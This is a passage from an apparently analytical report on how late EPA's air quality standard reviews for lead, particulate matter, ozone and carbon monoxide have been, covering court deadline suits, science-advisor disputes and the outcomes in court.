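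Cleaner gasoline also made the old standard look worse. At low exposures, each additional microgram of lead in the air seems to raise blood lead by more, and each additional microgram in the blood seems to lower IQ by more. One Chicago study found an air-to-blood ratio of 5.6 when air lead was near 1 µg/m³ and 16 when it was near 0.25. The same limit therefore allowed a more harmful increase in blood lead for a child in 2000 than for a heavily exposed child in 1978.

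It's difficult to say how many children this affected. In a simulated city neighborhood where the air just met the old limit, EPA estimated that the median child would lose 3.5 to 4.8 IQ points to lead from air. But EPA thought it extremely unlikely that city air across the country would rise to that limit, and the upper figure includes lead that had settled in soil and dust years earlier. EPA also had too few monitors to know how many places came close to the limit. The 2008 rule required monitors downwind of any source that emitted a ton or more of lead a year and in urban areas of at least 500,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead*.

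EPA's *Approval and Promulgation of Implementation Plans; State of Missouri* (2012) still listed Herculaneum as violating the 1978 limit as well as the new one, so the age of the standard was not the town's main problem. The Wardens' neighbors would have benefited if Missouri and EPA had enforced the 1978 limit.

A timely decision in 1990 would also have solved only part of the problem. Even at 0.5 µg/m³, the lowest option EPA staff offered, the 2008 method gives a loss of 4.4 IQ points with an air-to-blood ratio of only 5. The reviews due in 1995, 2000 and 2005 would probably have mattered more, because much of the evidence of harm at blood lead levels below 10 µg/dL came after 1990.

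### The 2016 decision and the review begun in 2020

The next review was due in November 2013. EPA published a proposal to keep the standard in January 2015 and took another 20 months to reach a final decision, apparently without a court order. In 2008, under a court order, it took less than six months to go from signing a proposal to cutting the standard tenfold.

In its *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2016), EPA kept both standards at 0.15 µg/m³ and concluded that the limit still protected at-risk groups, especially children. EPA had consulted its independent science advisors before proposing this, but not every expert group was satisfied. Reilly's *EPA Keeps Old Air Lead Standard Against Advice Of Health Panel* (2016) reported that Administrator Gina McCarthy signed the rule on a Friday and that EPA posted it online with no official announcement.

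The table uses the same method as the one for sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide.

| Review | Due | Finished | Years late | What forced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 1980 | November 2008 | 27.9 | 2004 suit | Cut from 1.5 to 0.15 µg/m³ |
| Second | November 2013 | October 2016 | 2.9 | No known suit | Kept |
| Third | October 2021 | Not finished | 5.0 so far | No known suit | None yet |

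The evidence lag before the 2008 rule was only 19 months if measured from CASAC's March 2007 letter, but CASAC gave that advice in a review that began 24 years after the first deadline. The lag was 18 years if measured from the 1990 staff paper, though the staff's options still included the existing level.

EPA began the third review in July 2020, 15 months before the deadline. *Lead (Pb) Standards*, EPA's list of notices, dates the first two volumes of the review plan to March 2022, a draft science assessment to March 2023 and the final assessment to February 2024. EPA took more than three and a half years to finish the science assessment, nearly as long as the entire court-ordered review took from its call for information to the signed rule. In November 2024, EPA published an update on how it would analyze risk and exposure, and CASAC held a teleconference two weeks later. As of October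 2025, EPA had not published a proposal. In March 2026, EPA's *Lead (Pb) Air Quality Standards* page still listed no policy assessment for this review. Nobody appears to have sued over the delay.

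## Particulate matter reviews under court schedules, 1987 to 2012

EPA finished three consecutive particulate matter reviews, in 1997, 2006 and 2012, on schedules that resulted from deadline suits. In the first of those suits, the agency warned the judge that a shorter schedule would damage the review. Opponents later challenged all three decisions in the D.C. Circuit, which offers a way to check that warning.

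### The 1987 standard and the Arizona suit

Particulate matter is a mixture of solid particles and droplets, and EPA regulates it mainly by size. The 1971 limits covered all particles the standard sampling device could collect, up to 25 to 45 micrometers across. In July 1987, six and a half years after the first deadline, EPA switched to particles of 10 micrometers or less, known as PM10. The new health limits were 150 µg/m³ over 24 hours and 50 µg/m³ over a year.

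The next review was due in July 1992, five years after that decision. EPA didn't announce one until April 1994, after the American Lung Association had sued the agency in Arizona. Mining and steel trade groups joined the case to argue that the limits were already too strict.

In *American Lung Association v. Browner* (1994), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, EPA conceded that it had broken the law, so the two sides argued only about the timetable. The association wanted a decision by December 31, 1995, or, failing that, within 18 months. EPA asked for more than four years, until December 1, 1998. It said that a few key studies had linked particles to illness and death at levels below the 1987 limits, that scientists disagreed about whether fine or coarse particles were responsible, and that research under way might help. EPA warned that if it had to decide sooner,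 opponents could attack the result as arbitrary.

Judge Marquez gave EPA until January 31, 1997, which was 22 months less than it wanted. The Act requires EPA's criteria to reflect the latest science, but it also requires a review every five years. He thought EPA's schedule, which would have left 11 years between decisions, met the first duty by violating the second. He reasoned that more study always improves a decision, so EPA could not justify delay on that ground and had to show that a faster schedule was impossible or infeasible. He also noted that in 1990 Congress had refused EPA's request to move the next deadline to 1998.

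Marquez built his schedule largely from EPA's own estimates. He kept the agency's dates for writing the criteria and for CASAC's review of them, and he gave CASAC the three months EPA had allowed for the staff paper. He removed review by the White House budget office, which he considered discretionary, along with CASAC's reviews of interim drafts and its part in designing the risk analysis. He also cut the comment period from 90 days to 60. He did not decide whether deadlines run from the fixed calendar or from the last completed review, because EPA was late either way.

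### The Six Cities and Cancer Society studies

Earlier researchers had compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities, but critics objected that they had not directly accounted for smoking. The Harvard Six Cities study, Dockery and colleagues' *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and adjusted for each person's smoking and other risks. The death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 47 percent). The excess deaths were from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, and were most closely associated with fine particles.

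Six cities is a small sample, and some other difference between them could have produced the same pattern. Pope and colleagues' *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality* (1995) used a much larger group, 552,138 adults in 151 metropolitan areas who had enrolled in an American Cancer Society study in 1982. The researchers matched them to 1980 pollution data for their areas and recorded deaths through 1989. After similar adjustments, the death rate was 17 percent higher in the areas with the most fine particle pollution than in those with the least (confidence interval 9 to 26 percent). When the researchers measured pollution by sulfate instead, the difference was 15 percent.

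Neither team could rule out unmeasured factors, and smoking had a much larger effect in both studies. Unlike smoking, though, air pollution is hard for people to avoid. Pope and colleagues found the higher death rates at pollution levels common in American cities, many of which met the 1987 limits.

### The first fine particle limits

Dockery and colleagues published their study in December 1993, two months after the starting date in EPA's schedule, and Pope and colleagues published theirs in March 1995, a month before EPA was due to finish drafting the criteria. The review could therefore use both studies. It also had to settle whether fine or coarse particles did the damage, a question EPA had described to the judge as unresolved.

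EPA published its decision on July 18, 1997, five and a half months after Marquez's date but 16 months before its own. It set the first limits for PM2.5, particles of 2.5 micrometers or less, which come mostly from burning fuel and from gases that react in the air. The annual limit was 15 µg/m³, averaged over three years, and the 24-hour limit was 65 µg/m³. EPA kept using PM10 to measure coarser particles.

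The two cohort studies supported the annual limit but did not determine it. EPA considered the available studies of long-term exposure less reliable than those of short-term exposure, which link changes in pollution to deaths and illness soon afterward. It found that the evidence of short-term harm was strongest at concentrations near the annual average, so an annual limit would reduce the risks of both short-term and long-term exposure. EPA set the limit just below the average concentrations in places where researchers had found significant effects.

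Industry groups and others sued. In 1999 a D.C. Circuit panel held that the evidence "amply justifies" separate limits for fine particles, but it threw out the revised PM10 limits. PM10 includes fine particles, and EPA had not explained how the two sets of limits would work together. The panel also held that EPA's reading of the Act gave it power that the Constitution reserves to Congress. The Supreme Court reversed that holding in *Whitman*, the same 2001 ruling that barred EPA from considering cost. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit rejected the remaining challenges to the PM2.5 limits.

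Meeting the new limits took much longer than setting them. The Congressional Research Service's *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards* (January 2005) described the limits as "only now being implemented." That year EPA named 39 areas that violated them, and the states' clean-up plans for those areas were not due until April 2008, according to EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2006).

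### The 2006 decision against CASAC's advice

EPA announced the next review in October 1997, three months after finishing the last one, and had almost five years to complete it. By May 2002, two months before the deadline, it had written a third draft of the criteria. Then the Health Effects Institute, a research body that EPA and industry fund equally, announced that researchers at Johns Hopkins University had found problems with how several important studies used statistical software. EPA encouraged the researchers to redo their analyses, and the institute convened a panel to review them. EPA included the corrected results in a fourth draft in June 2003.

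Environmental groups had sued that March over the missed deadline, and in July a judge entered a consent decree. The decree, as later modified, required EPA to sign a proposal by December 20, 2005, and a final rule by September 27, 2006. EPA met both dates.

Administrator Stephen Johnson cut the 24-hour limit from 65 to 35 µg/m³ but kept the annual limit at 15. In June 2005, CASAC had opposed keeping the annual limit at 15, and in March 2006 it asked him to reconsider and recommended 13 to 14. Johnson based the annual limit only on studies of long-term exposure and relied on the 24-hour limit to deal with short-term exposure. The average concentrations in the Six Cities and Cancer Society studies were 18 and 17.7 µg/m³, so an annual limit of 15 was below both.

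CASAC objected that some cities have fairly dirty air all year but rarely have a very bad day, so they could meet a 24-hour limit of 35 without doing anything. Studies in Phoenix, in Santa Clara County, California, and in eight Canadian cities had found harm from short-term exposure even though annual averages there were below 15.

The D.C. Circuit mostly agreed with CASAC in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009). EPA had used the short-term studies to set the annual limit in 1997, and the judges found that it had not adequately explained why it now ignored them. EPA argued that reducing pollution on the worst days would also reduce it on ordinary days, as had happened in Philadelphia and Los Angeles. But according to EPA's own source, those declines came from programs that probably targeted other pollutants, and an area that already met the 24-hour limit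 would not have to reduce pollution on its worst days.

EPA had also discounted two studies of children's lungs. One, from Southern California, had linked fine particles to slower lung growth, and EPA's staff thought that giving it appreciable weight would point to an annual limit of 13. The judges also sent back the secondary standard, because EPA had never said how much visibility it was trying to protect.

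EPA won on other points. The state petitioners relied on a risk assessment that predicted about 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under Johnson's limits, and perhaps 80 percent fewer if the annual limit were 12. EPA replied that the underlying studies had not established the harm at low concentrations that the assessment assumed, and the judges accepted that. They also accepted EPA's use of the two cohort studies, since some of the deaths in years when the air was cleaner than 15 might have resulted from dirtier air that people had breathed earlier.

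The court left the annual limit in force while EPA reconsidered it, because removing it would have taken away the protection it gave.

### The 2012 suits

EPA began another review right after the 2006 decision. It finished the science assessment in December 2009 and the policy assessment in April 2011, but had not published a proposal by the October 2011 deadline. The petitioners in the 2009 case had asked the D.C. Circuit to set a date for EPA's response to that ruling, but the court declined because EPA had committed itself to a schedule. Section 109(d)(1) did set a deadline for the review, so in February 2012 the American Lung Association, the National Parks Conservation Association and 11 states filed suits to enforce it.

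EPA did not contest that it was late. It planned to finish by August 15, 2013, about a year after it expected to issue a proposal. Gina McCarthy, then head of its air office, told the court that the agency needed that long because there was a great deal of new science, it was considering a separate secondary standard, and staff were busy with other rules. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered in Earthjustice's *Reply to Defendant EPA's Opposition to Application for Preliminary and Permanent Injunction* (2012) that EPA had already evaluated the science and that it had gone from proposal to final rule in no more than nine months in earlier reviews, even with White House review. The filing is one side's argument, but EPA's own record supports both points.

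Judge Robert Wilkins ordered EPA to sign a proposal by June 14, 2012, and to close the comment period within nine weeks of publication. The parties settled the rest, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree* (2012) required a final decision by December 14, the date the plaintiffs had requested in May. EPA issued the rule that day and cut the annual limit from 15 to 12 µg/m³.

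### Whether the schedules harmed the science

The case that court schedules weakened the reviews is strongest for 1997, when a judge removed steps from the review over EPA's objection. The most important loss was probably CASAC's part in the interim drafts and the risk analysis, since EPA sent the rule to the White House anyway, according to Earthjustice. The D.C. Circuit's later rejection of the PM10 limits could also be a sign of haste. But EPA kept PM10 as its measure for coarse particles in 2006, after a nine-year review, and this time the court upheld it. EPA explained that city air contains more fine particles, so a PM10 limit leaves less room for coarse particles in cities, where EPA thought they were most harmful. EPA had lacked an explanation in 1997, and more time might have helped it find one.

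More time is less likely to have improved the fine particle limits. The most useful check on the two cohort studies was an independent reanalysis for the Health Effects Institute, published in 2000, more than a year after the date EPA had asked for. EPA still gave those studies the greatest weight in 2006.

The 2006 review had the most generous schedule and did worst in court. EPA had time to write five versions of the criteria, including drafts, and the judges did not find that any important evidence was missing. They used CASAC's letters and the staff paper, both finished under the decree, to show that the Administrator had not dealt with the evidence. The Legal Planet blog post *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009) noted how much weight the advisers' and staff's views carried in the ruling, even though political appointees had overridden them.

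The software problem is better evidence for EPA's side. If a court had forced the agency to finish on time in July 2002, the decision would have rested partly on calculations that researchers were about to redo. The decree came a year later and allowed for the correction.

Court schedules can also shut out new studies, though the schedule probably made little difference to the outcome in 2006. EPA reviewed recent research only provisionally that year and found that it generally strengthened the evidence, in some cases at lower concentrations than before. EPA decided that reopening the criteria was unnecessary "even if there were time to do so under the court order." It normally leaves such studies for the next review, with or without a court order.

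The question hardly arose in 2012, because EPA had finished its scientific work before anyone sued and the court controlled only the rulemaking. The D.C. Circuit rejected an industry challenge to the new limit in 2014. Judges defer heavily to EPA on science, so winning in court is a modest test, but EPA had told Marquez it would fail that test.

### Lateness and evidence lag

The table again counts from one Federal Register publication to the next.

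| Due | Finished | Years late | What forced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | July 1997 | 5.0 | *Browner* suit | First PM2.5 limits: 15 µg/m³ annual, 65 µg/m³ 24-hour |
| July 2002 | October 2006 | 4.2 | 2003 suit | 24-hour limit cut to 35; annual limit kept at 15 |
| October 2011 | January 2013 | 1.2 | 2012 suits | Annual limit cut to 12 |

The fixed calendar called for seven reviews from 1980 through 2012, and EPA completed four, including the one in 1987.

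EPA's five-year delay in the 1990s mattered less than the table suggests. If EPA had finished on time in July 1992, neither cohort study would have been available, and its next review would have been due in July 1997, the month it adopted the PM2.5 limits. Under the fixed calendar, EPA would have had a deadline at the end of 1995, when both studies were available, so the limits could have come about a year and a half sooner. The evidence lag was about a year, counting from July 1996, when EPA staff recommended limits on fine particles.

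The lag for the annual limit was far longer. CASAC advised against keeping it at 15 in June 2005, and EPA published the cut to 12 in January 2013, seven years and seven months later. EPA took 16 months of that time to finish the 2006 decision and another 15 months after the October 2011 deadline. The other five years were the interval that the Act allows between reviews. The 2009 ruling came in the middle of that interval and did not shorten it. A deadline suit could have saved at most the 15 months, because Johnson had completed his review in 2006 and the next was not due until October 2011.

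## Ozone reviews, from the 1993 decision to the accelerated review of 2020

EPA has rarely finished an ozone review on time while also using current science. In March 1993, it finished one on a court's schedule and acknowledged that it had not assessed more than 1,000 newer studies. In 1994, it warned the judge in the particulate matter case that a court deadline would similarly force it to decide before important research was ready. In December 2020, it finished another ozone review only about two months late, then announced ten months later that it would reconsider the result.

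### The 1993 decision and the studies it left out

Ground-level ozone, a component of smog, forms when nitrogen oxides and vapors from fuels and other sources react in sunlight. It irritates the lungs and aggravates asthma. In 1979, EPA set the primary and secondary standards at 120 ppb, averaged over one hour, and let areas exceed that level on an average of one day a year. EPA finished this first ozone review almost two years before the first statutory deadline.

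EPA began updating the ozone criteria in 1982. CASAC approved them in 1986, and EPA then wrote a supplement because important studies kept appearing. In May 1989, CASAC told the Administrator that the supplement and the staff paper gave him an adequate basis to keep or change the standards. EPA made no decision for more than two years. The American Lung Association sued in New York in October 1991, and the court ordered a proposal by August 1, 1992 and a final decision by March 1, 1993. EPA signed both on their due dates.

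By then, the evidence was out of date. Most of the older laboratory studies had tested volunteers for one to three hours. At 120 to 150 ppb, during very heavy exercise, even the most sensitive lost only 9 to 16 percent of their lung function, with few symptoms. Administrator William Reilly judged that these effects were not "adverse" in the legal sense, though CASAC's members disagreed on this. Newer studies tested exposures of six to eight hours, closer to a summer day outdoors, and found effects at 120 ppb and below. A one-hour limit controls such long exposures only indirectly. But EPA's review covered evidence only through early 1989, when CASAC had considered the data on long exposures inadequate.

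In its *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (1993), EPA estimated that it would need two to three years to assess the new studies and prepare recommendations. Fourteen of the 27 written comments opposed keeping the standard, and several commenters complained that EPA was relying on "stale" data. A former CASAC chairman submitted a review of the newer research and concluded that the committee would probably not reach the same conclusions it had in 1989.

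EPA answered that the Act requires standards to rest on criteria that CASAC has reviewed, so it could not use the new studies until they had gone through that process. It could have written another supplement, but it believed its freedom to delay was limited, and it had already missed the 1985 and 1990 deadlines. It decided to finish the old review and start the next one immediately.

That was a reasonable choice. EPA would have needed the same two to three years to assess the new studies whether or not it issued a decision first. The more harmful delay came between 1989 and 1991, when EPA had a finished scientific record and made no decision. If it had decided in 1990, its next review would have been due in 1995.

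### The revisions of 1997 and 2008

The new Administrator, Carol Browner, told EPA staff to look for every way to speed up the next review. EPA finished it in July 1997, eight months before it was due, counting five years from the 1993 decision. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (1997) replaced the one-hour limit with 80 ppb averaged over eight hours. To check whether an area meets the new limit, EPA takes the mean of the area's fourth-highest daily eight-hour averages from three years.

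The newer studies had supported this decision, and nothing in the record suggests that a deadline suit forced it. But EPA then spent years defending it, because the challenges that reached the Supreme Court in *Whitman* lasted until 2002. The D.C. Circuit had also told EPA in 1999 to consider whether ground-level ozone protects people by blocking some ultraviolet light, as ozone high in the atmosphere does. EPA reaffirmed the health limit in January 2003.

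By then the next review, due in July 2002, was six months overdue. EPA had asked the public for studies in September 2000. The March 2003 suit that produced the consent decree on particulate matter also covered ozone, and in March 2008 EPA cut both ozone standards from 80 to 75 ppb.

CASAC unanimously recommended a health limit of 60 to 70 ppb in October 2006. Administrator Stephen Johnson, who had also rejected its advice on the annual fine particle limit, set the ozone limit above that range. EPA adopted a limit of 70 ppb, the top of the range, nine years after CASAC's recommendation.

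### The early revision that the White House stopped

Johnson's successor, Lisa Jackson, tried to shorten that wait. EPA announced in September 2009 that it would reconsider the 2008 standards, and in January 2010 it proposed a health limit of 60 to 70 ppb. The agency could move quickly because it planned to use the scientific record from the 2008 decision instead of writing new criteria. In July 2011 it sent the White House a draft final rule with a limit of 70 ppb.

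On September 2, 2011, President Obama asked Jackson to withdraw the draft. He said he wanted to reduce regulatory burdens and uncertainty while the economy was recovering. He also did not want states to start carrying out a standard that EPA was due to reconsider in 2013. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, added that the draft relied on science collected in 2006. Critics blamed industry lobbying and the coming election, and the official reasons don't rule that out.

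The argument about old science deserves some weight, because states would have had to plan for a limit based on five-year-old evidence and possibly plan again two years later. But the argument depended on EPA finishing the next review in 2013. EPA finished it in October 2015 and, after considering the newer science, chose 70 ppb, the same limit as in the withdrawn draft. Meanwhile, the weaker limit had stayed in effect for four more years.

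The White House could stop the revision because early revisions are optional. Nobody could bring a deadline suit until March 2013. In its later history of the episode, EPA left out the President's request and said only that it had combined the reconsideration with the periodic review already under way. The D.C. Circuit had put challenges to the 2008 standards on hold during the reconsideration and did not decide them until July 2013, when it upheld the health limit and sent the secondary standard back to EPA.

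### The 2014 order and the 70 ppb limit

The Sierra Club, the American Lung Association and two other groups sued in the Northern District of California in 2013, after the new deadline passed. They asked for a proposal by December 1, 2014 and a final rule by October 1, 2015. EPA (2014) told the court those dates were not reasonable but wanted only six more weeks. The consulting firm ALL4's *Countdown to Ozone NAAQS* (2014) reported that EPA wanted the time to work on a secondary standard.

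The day after the hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave the plaintiffs the dates they wanted. She explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2014) that EPA had not produced a detailed project plan with internal deadlines, shown how it estimated the time needed to read comments, or asked CASAC how long its advice would take. She called EPA's case "gross generalities." The judge in the lead case had studied EPA's schedule closely and cut it by ten months, but EPA gave Gonzalez Rogers little detail to examine.

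The order left the scientific review intact. CASAC's ozone panel had already met in March 2014 to discuss a second draft of the policy assessment, and CASAC sent its advice in June, five months before the proposal was due (CASAC 2014). It agreed that the evidence supported a limit of 70 ppb but, as policy advice, also supported a lower one. EPA proposed revisions in late 2014 and signed the final rule on October 1, 2015, the last day the order allowed. The rule lowered both standards from 75 to 70 ppb. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld the health limit against challenges from industry groups and states that thought it too strict and from health groups that thought it too weak.

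### The accelerated review of 2018 to 2020

In May 2018, Administrator Scott Pruitt ordered staff to begin the next ozone review and finish any revision by October 2020. "Meet statutory deadlines" was the first of five principles in his memo. Pruitt (2018) wrote that EPA had routinely taken twice the five years allowed, and he quoted a former CASAC chair who complained in 2006 that the agency always had to "hurry things along" to meet court deadlines. He told staff to replace the usual opening workshop with a fuller request for information and to consider combining the science, risk and policy assessments. According to E&E News' *Pruitt outlines plan to overhaul Clean Air Act reviews*, he also moved the end of the particulate matter review from 2022 to December 2020, putting the end of both reviews within President Trump's term.

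EPA called for studies in June 2018, 28 months before the October 2020 deadline. The previous two ozone reviews had each taken more than seven years from that step. The time was short mainly because EPA had waited two years and eight months after the 2015 decision to start. The review that ended in 1997 took just under five years and included a full criteria document and a separate staff paper, so EPA could probably have met the 2020 deadline without changing the process much if it had started early in 2016.

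EPA instead saved time by putting the risk and exposure analyses in appendices to the policy assessment, so CASAC no longer reviewed them as separate documents. It also released the draft science assessment in September 2019 and the draft policy assessment five weeks later, before CASAC had commented on the science. CASAC discussed both drafts at one meeting in December.

The loss of the ozone panel drew more criticism than any other change. Pruitt had asked in his memo for nominations to one, but in October 2018, under his successor Andrew Wheeler, EPA gave the panel's job to the seven members of CASAC alone. Three of the seven asked EPA that December to bring the panel back. In September 2019, Wheeler appointed 12 consultants, who answered written questions that CASAC members sent through the chair but did not deliberate with the committee. He chose six of the ten nominees with industry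 ties and six of the 43 academics, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Timeline of Changes to the Air Quality Standards Review Process*.

Eighteen members of the CASAC Ozone Review Panel from the previous review, including two former chairs of CASAC, objected in a joint letter, *Advice from the former U.S. EPA Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee Ozone* (2019). They asked EPA to suspend the review until it had fixed the process. A group of law professors later made a related complaint in their *Legal scholar comment letter*, which quoted Christopher Frey, CASAC's chair from 2012 to 2015. Frey said that the committee lacked expertise in epidemiology, exposure assessment, and the effects of ozone on plants and climate.

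Six of the seven CASAC members favored keeping the health standard, and one favored tightening it. The committee's final report in February 2020 recommended no change to the limit but urged EPA to restore the panel. Wheeler replied in April that he would keep to the 2020 schedule and that EPA would take up CASAC's more significant unresolved comments in future science assessments. In July, EPA proposed keeping both standards, and it published its final decision to do so on December 31, 2020.

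The review finished two months late. In *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA* (2020), the journalist Sean Reilly reported that EPA's regulatory agenda scheduled the review to finish in January 2021. An EPA spokeswoman disputed that this meant missing the deadline, saying Wheeler would sign the rule by the end of the year. John Bachmann, a former senior official in EPA's air office, told Reilly that the two simultaneous reviews were "just a lot for EPA to do."

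### How EPA defended the faster process

Wheeler argued that the Act calls for a continual cycle, in which each review begins as soon as the last one ends, so a comment that EPA can't deal with in one review can wait for the next. That reasoning is sound if the next review is prompt, and it resembles what EPA did in 1993. But in 1993 EPA put off considering studies that nobody had yet assessed, while in 2020 it put off dealing with its own advisers' criticisms of the assessment it was about to use.

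EPA argued in its *Review of the Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2020) that the consultants gave CASAC the expertise it needed in a "focused, efficient and transparent" way. The Act requires only the seven-member committee, so EPA was probably free to drop the panel. But consultants who only answer questions cannot raise a problem no committee member thought to ask about.

EPA acknowledged that CASAC did not usually review first drafts of both assessments together, but pointed to earlier reviews in which CASAC had looked at a draft policy assessment alongside a draft science assessment. Those examples don't justify what EPA did for ozone, because the science assessment in each was in at least its second draft.

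EPA had a better case on how current its science was. Its literature search ran to March 2018, two years and nine months before the decision. The gap had been four years and three months for the 2015 decision and about four years for the 1993 one. Commenters cited still newer studies, but EPA provisionally reviewed them and found that they did not change its broad conclusions. The law professors objected in Legal Planet's *40 Legal Scholars Urge EPA to Withdraw Proposed Ozone NAAQS* (2020) that a shortened process could not ensure up-to-date, high-quality science. The short process left a smaller gap than the long ones, but the criticism about quality is stronger, because fewer experts had checked how EPA interpreted the studies.

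The table counts lateness in the same way as the earlier ones.

| Due | Finished | Years late | What forced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | March 1993 | 9.1 | 1991 suit | Kept at 120 ppb over one hour |
| March 1998 | July 1997 | 0.6 early | No known deadline suit | Replaced by 80 ppb over eight hours |
| July 2002 | March 2008 | 5.7 | 2003 suit | Cut to 75 ppb |
| March 2013 | October 2015 | 2.6 | 2013 suit | Cut to 70 ppb |
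| October 2020 | December 2020 | 0.2 | Pruitt's memo | Kept |

Under the fixed calendar, however, the 2020 review was on time, because one of the deadlines fell on December 31, 2020, the day EPA published the decision. By then nine ozone reviews had come due, and EPA had completed only six, including the one in 1979.

### What the 2020 decision left unsettled

The oldest open question concerned plants. In December 1988, CASAC was already discussing evidence that ozone's damage to crops depends more on exposure over a whole season than on brief peaks. EPA put the question off in 1993 because the right measure was still uncertain. EPA has completed four reviews since then, and each time it made the secondary standard identical to the health standard.

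The D.C. Circuit has twice found EPA's reasons inadequate. After the court sent back the 2008 standard, EPA judged how well the 2015 limit protected plants using a seasonal index called W126, which adds up ozone over the growing season and counts high concentrations more heavily. In 2019 the court held that EPA had not explained why it averaged the index over three years, or why it had set no level to prevent visible injury to leaves. EPA had to respond to that ruling in its 2020 review, on the accelerated schedule. The Environmental Protection Network, a group critical of the administration's policies, complained in *EPN Comments on Draft Policy Assessment for Ozone* (2019) that the draft assessment did not analyze any alternative standards. EPA kept the standard and gave a fuller explanation, and all of CASAC agreed with keeping it.

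States and health and environmental groups challenged the 2020 decision early in 2021, reopening the dispute over the health limit, and the D.C. Circuit put their cases on hold that February. In October, under Administrator Michael Regan, EPA announced it would reconsider the decision. It planned to reuse the 2020 science assessment and write only a new policy assessment, which would have been much quicker than a full review.

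Regan had replaced the members of CASAC, and the new committee wanted to examine the science assessment first. In November 2022 it accepted the 2020 assessment as an adequate basis for decisions but found that the evidence in it supported a stronger secondary standard. EPA staff had meanwhile recommended keeping the health limit at 70 ppb, and repeated this in a second draft in March 2023. That June, a majority of CASAC recommended 55 to 60 ppb. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for Ozone*, the committee said the staff had relied too heavily on laboratory studies of volunteers and on modeled exposures, and wanted them to make more use of epidemiology and of evidence about children and outdoor workers.

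Two committees had therefore read the same science assessment and reached opposite conclusions. Their members disagreed mainly about how much weight to give epidemiology, not about more recent studies. The 2020 committee had no epidemiologist and no panel to consult on the subject. A slower review with a panel would at least have brought out that disagreement before EPA decided. It might not have changed the limit, because EPA's staff supported 70 ppb under both administrations, the second time without a pressing deadline.

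EPA never resolved the disagreement. In August 2023, 22 months into the separate reconsideration, it dropped that effort and told CASAC that it would start a new statutory review. It had not finished the new review as of June 2026. The challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to take up their cases again because EPA no longer planned to act on the 2020 decision. In February 2024, at EPA's request, the court sent the decision back to the agency without striking it down. The 70 ppb limit stayed in force, and no court ruled on whether the accelerated review had been lawful.

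## Carbon monoxide and the overdue reviews that nobody sues over

EPA set its carbon monoxide limits in 1971 and has never changed their levels. It has finished three reviews of them, the last in August 2011 after a deadline suit, and it should have finished a fourth by August 2016. EPA's reviews of lead, nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide and ozone are also overdue. In April 2026 Jenner & Block surveyed all five overdue reviews and found no suit pending over any of them.

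### The limits of 1971

Carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns incompletely, and outdoors it comes mostly from vehicles. It binds to hemoglobin and reduces how much oxygen the blood can carry, so people with heart disease are at the greatest risk. The health standard allows 9 parts per million (ppm) averaged over eight hours and 35 ppm over one hour. An area may exceed each limit once a year.

EPA came closest to tightening the standard in 1980, when it proposed cutting the one-hour limit to 25 ppm. The proposal relied on experiments with heart patients by the cardiologist Wilbert Aronow. In 1983 EPA learned of doubts about his research and asked outside experts to examine it, and they advised the agency not to rely on it. EPA dropped the proposed cut, kept both health limits in September 1985 and revoked the secondary standard. Because the review ran late, EPA avoided a mistake it might have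 made on schedule, as it did with the software error in the particulate matter studies.

Better experiments followed, including one that Allred and colleagues reported in 1989. In it, 63 men with coronary artery disease breathed carbon monoxide and then exercised. When the gas occupied about 2 percent of their hemoglobin, signs of strain on the heart appeared about 5 percent sooner than when they had breathed clean air. At about 4 percent, the signs appeared about 12 percent sooner. In 1994 EPA judged that the existing limits protected against such effects.

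The next review took 17 years. Communities for a Better Environment, a California group, sued over the missed deadline, and EPA finished in 2011 on a court's schedule. CASAC's panel thought the evidence could support keeping the limits but preferred lower ones. EPA kept the limits. It gave less weight to the epidemiology, partly because carbon monoxide rises and falls with other pollutants from traffic. It also required new monitors beside busy roads in large cities. The D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to the decision in 2014.

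| Due | Finished | Years late | What forced it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1980 | September 1985 | 4.7 | No known suit | Health limits kept, secondary standard revoked |
| September 1990 | August 1994 | 3.9 | No known suit | Kept |
| August 1999 | August 2011 | 12.1 | Deadline suit | Kept |
| August 2016 | Not finished | 10.3 so far | No known suit | None yet |

### Whether the carbon monoxide delay matters

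The overdue carbon monoxide review probably makes little difference, judging by measured concentrations. Catalytic converters and cleaner engines have cut typical peak concentrations by more than 80 percent since 1980, to less than a third of the eight-hour limit. The last areas that EPA had classed as violating the standard returned to compliance in 2010. If EPA halved both the one-hour and eight-hour limits, most of the country would already comply.

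Newer research gives some reason to re-examine the standard. In 2021 the World Health Organization added a guideline of 4 milligrams per cubic meter over 24 hours, about 3.5 ppm, based on studies of hospital admissions for heart attacks. The same year, Chen and colleagues found that daily deaths in 337 cities in 18 countries rose by about 0.9 percent for each extra milligram per cubic meter of carbon monoxide on the previous day, with no sign of a safe level.

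But the association disappeared when Chen and colleagues adjusted for nitrogen dioxide. Vehicles emit both gases, so carbon monoxide may simply have been a marker for traffic fumes. In that case a stricter carbon monoxide limit would be the wrong remedy, and people who live near busy roads would gain more from the nitrogen dioxide review, which is also overdue. If carbon monoxide does cause some of the deaths, a stricter limit would help people with heart disease, but only if EPA set it far below any it has considered. In either case, the standards cover only outdoor air, so they would not prevent the most obvious danger of the gas, accidental poisoning indoors by heaters and generators.

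A review could be useful even if it left the limits unchanged. States run monitors and maintenance plans for carbon monoxide, which now rarely comes near its limit. A finding that the limit is either far too loose or no longer important would help them decide what to do with that work.

### Where each review stands

The table gives the position in early December 2026, counting five years from the last completed review.

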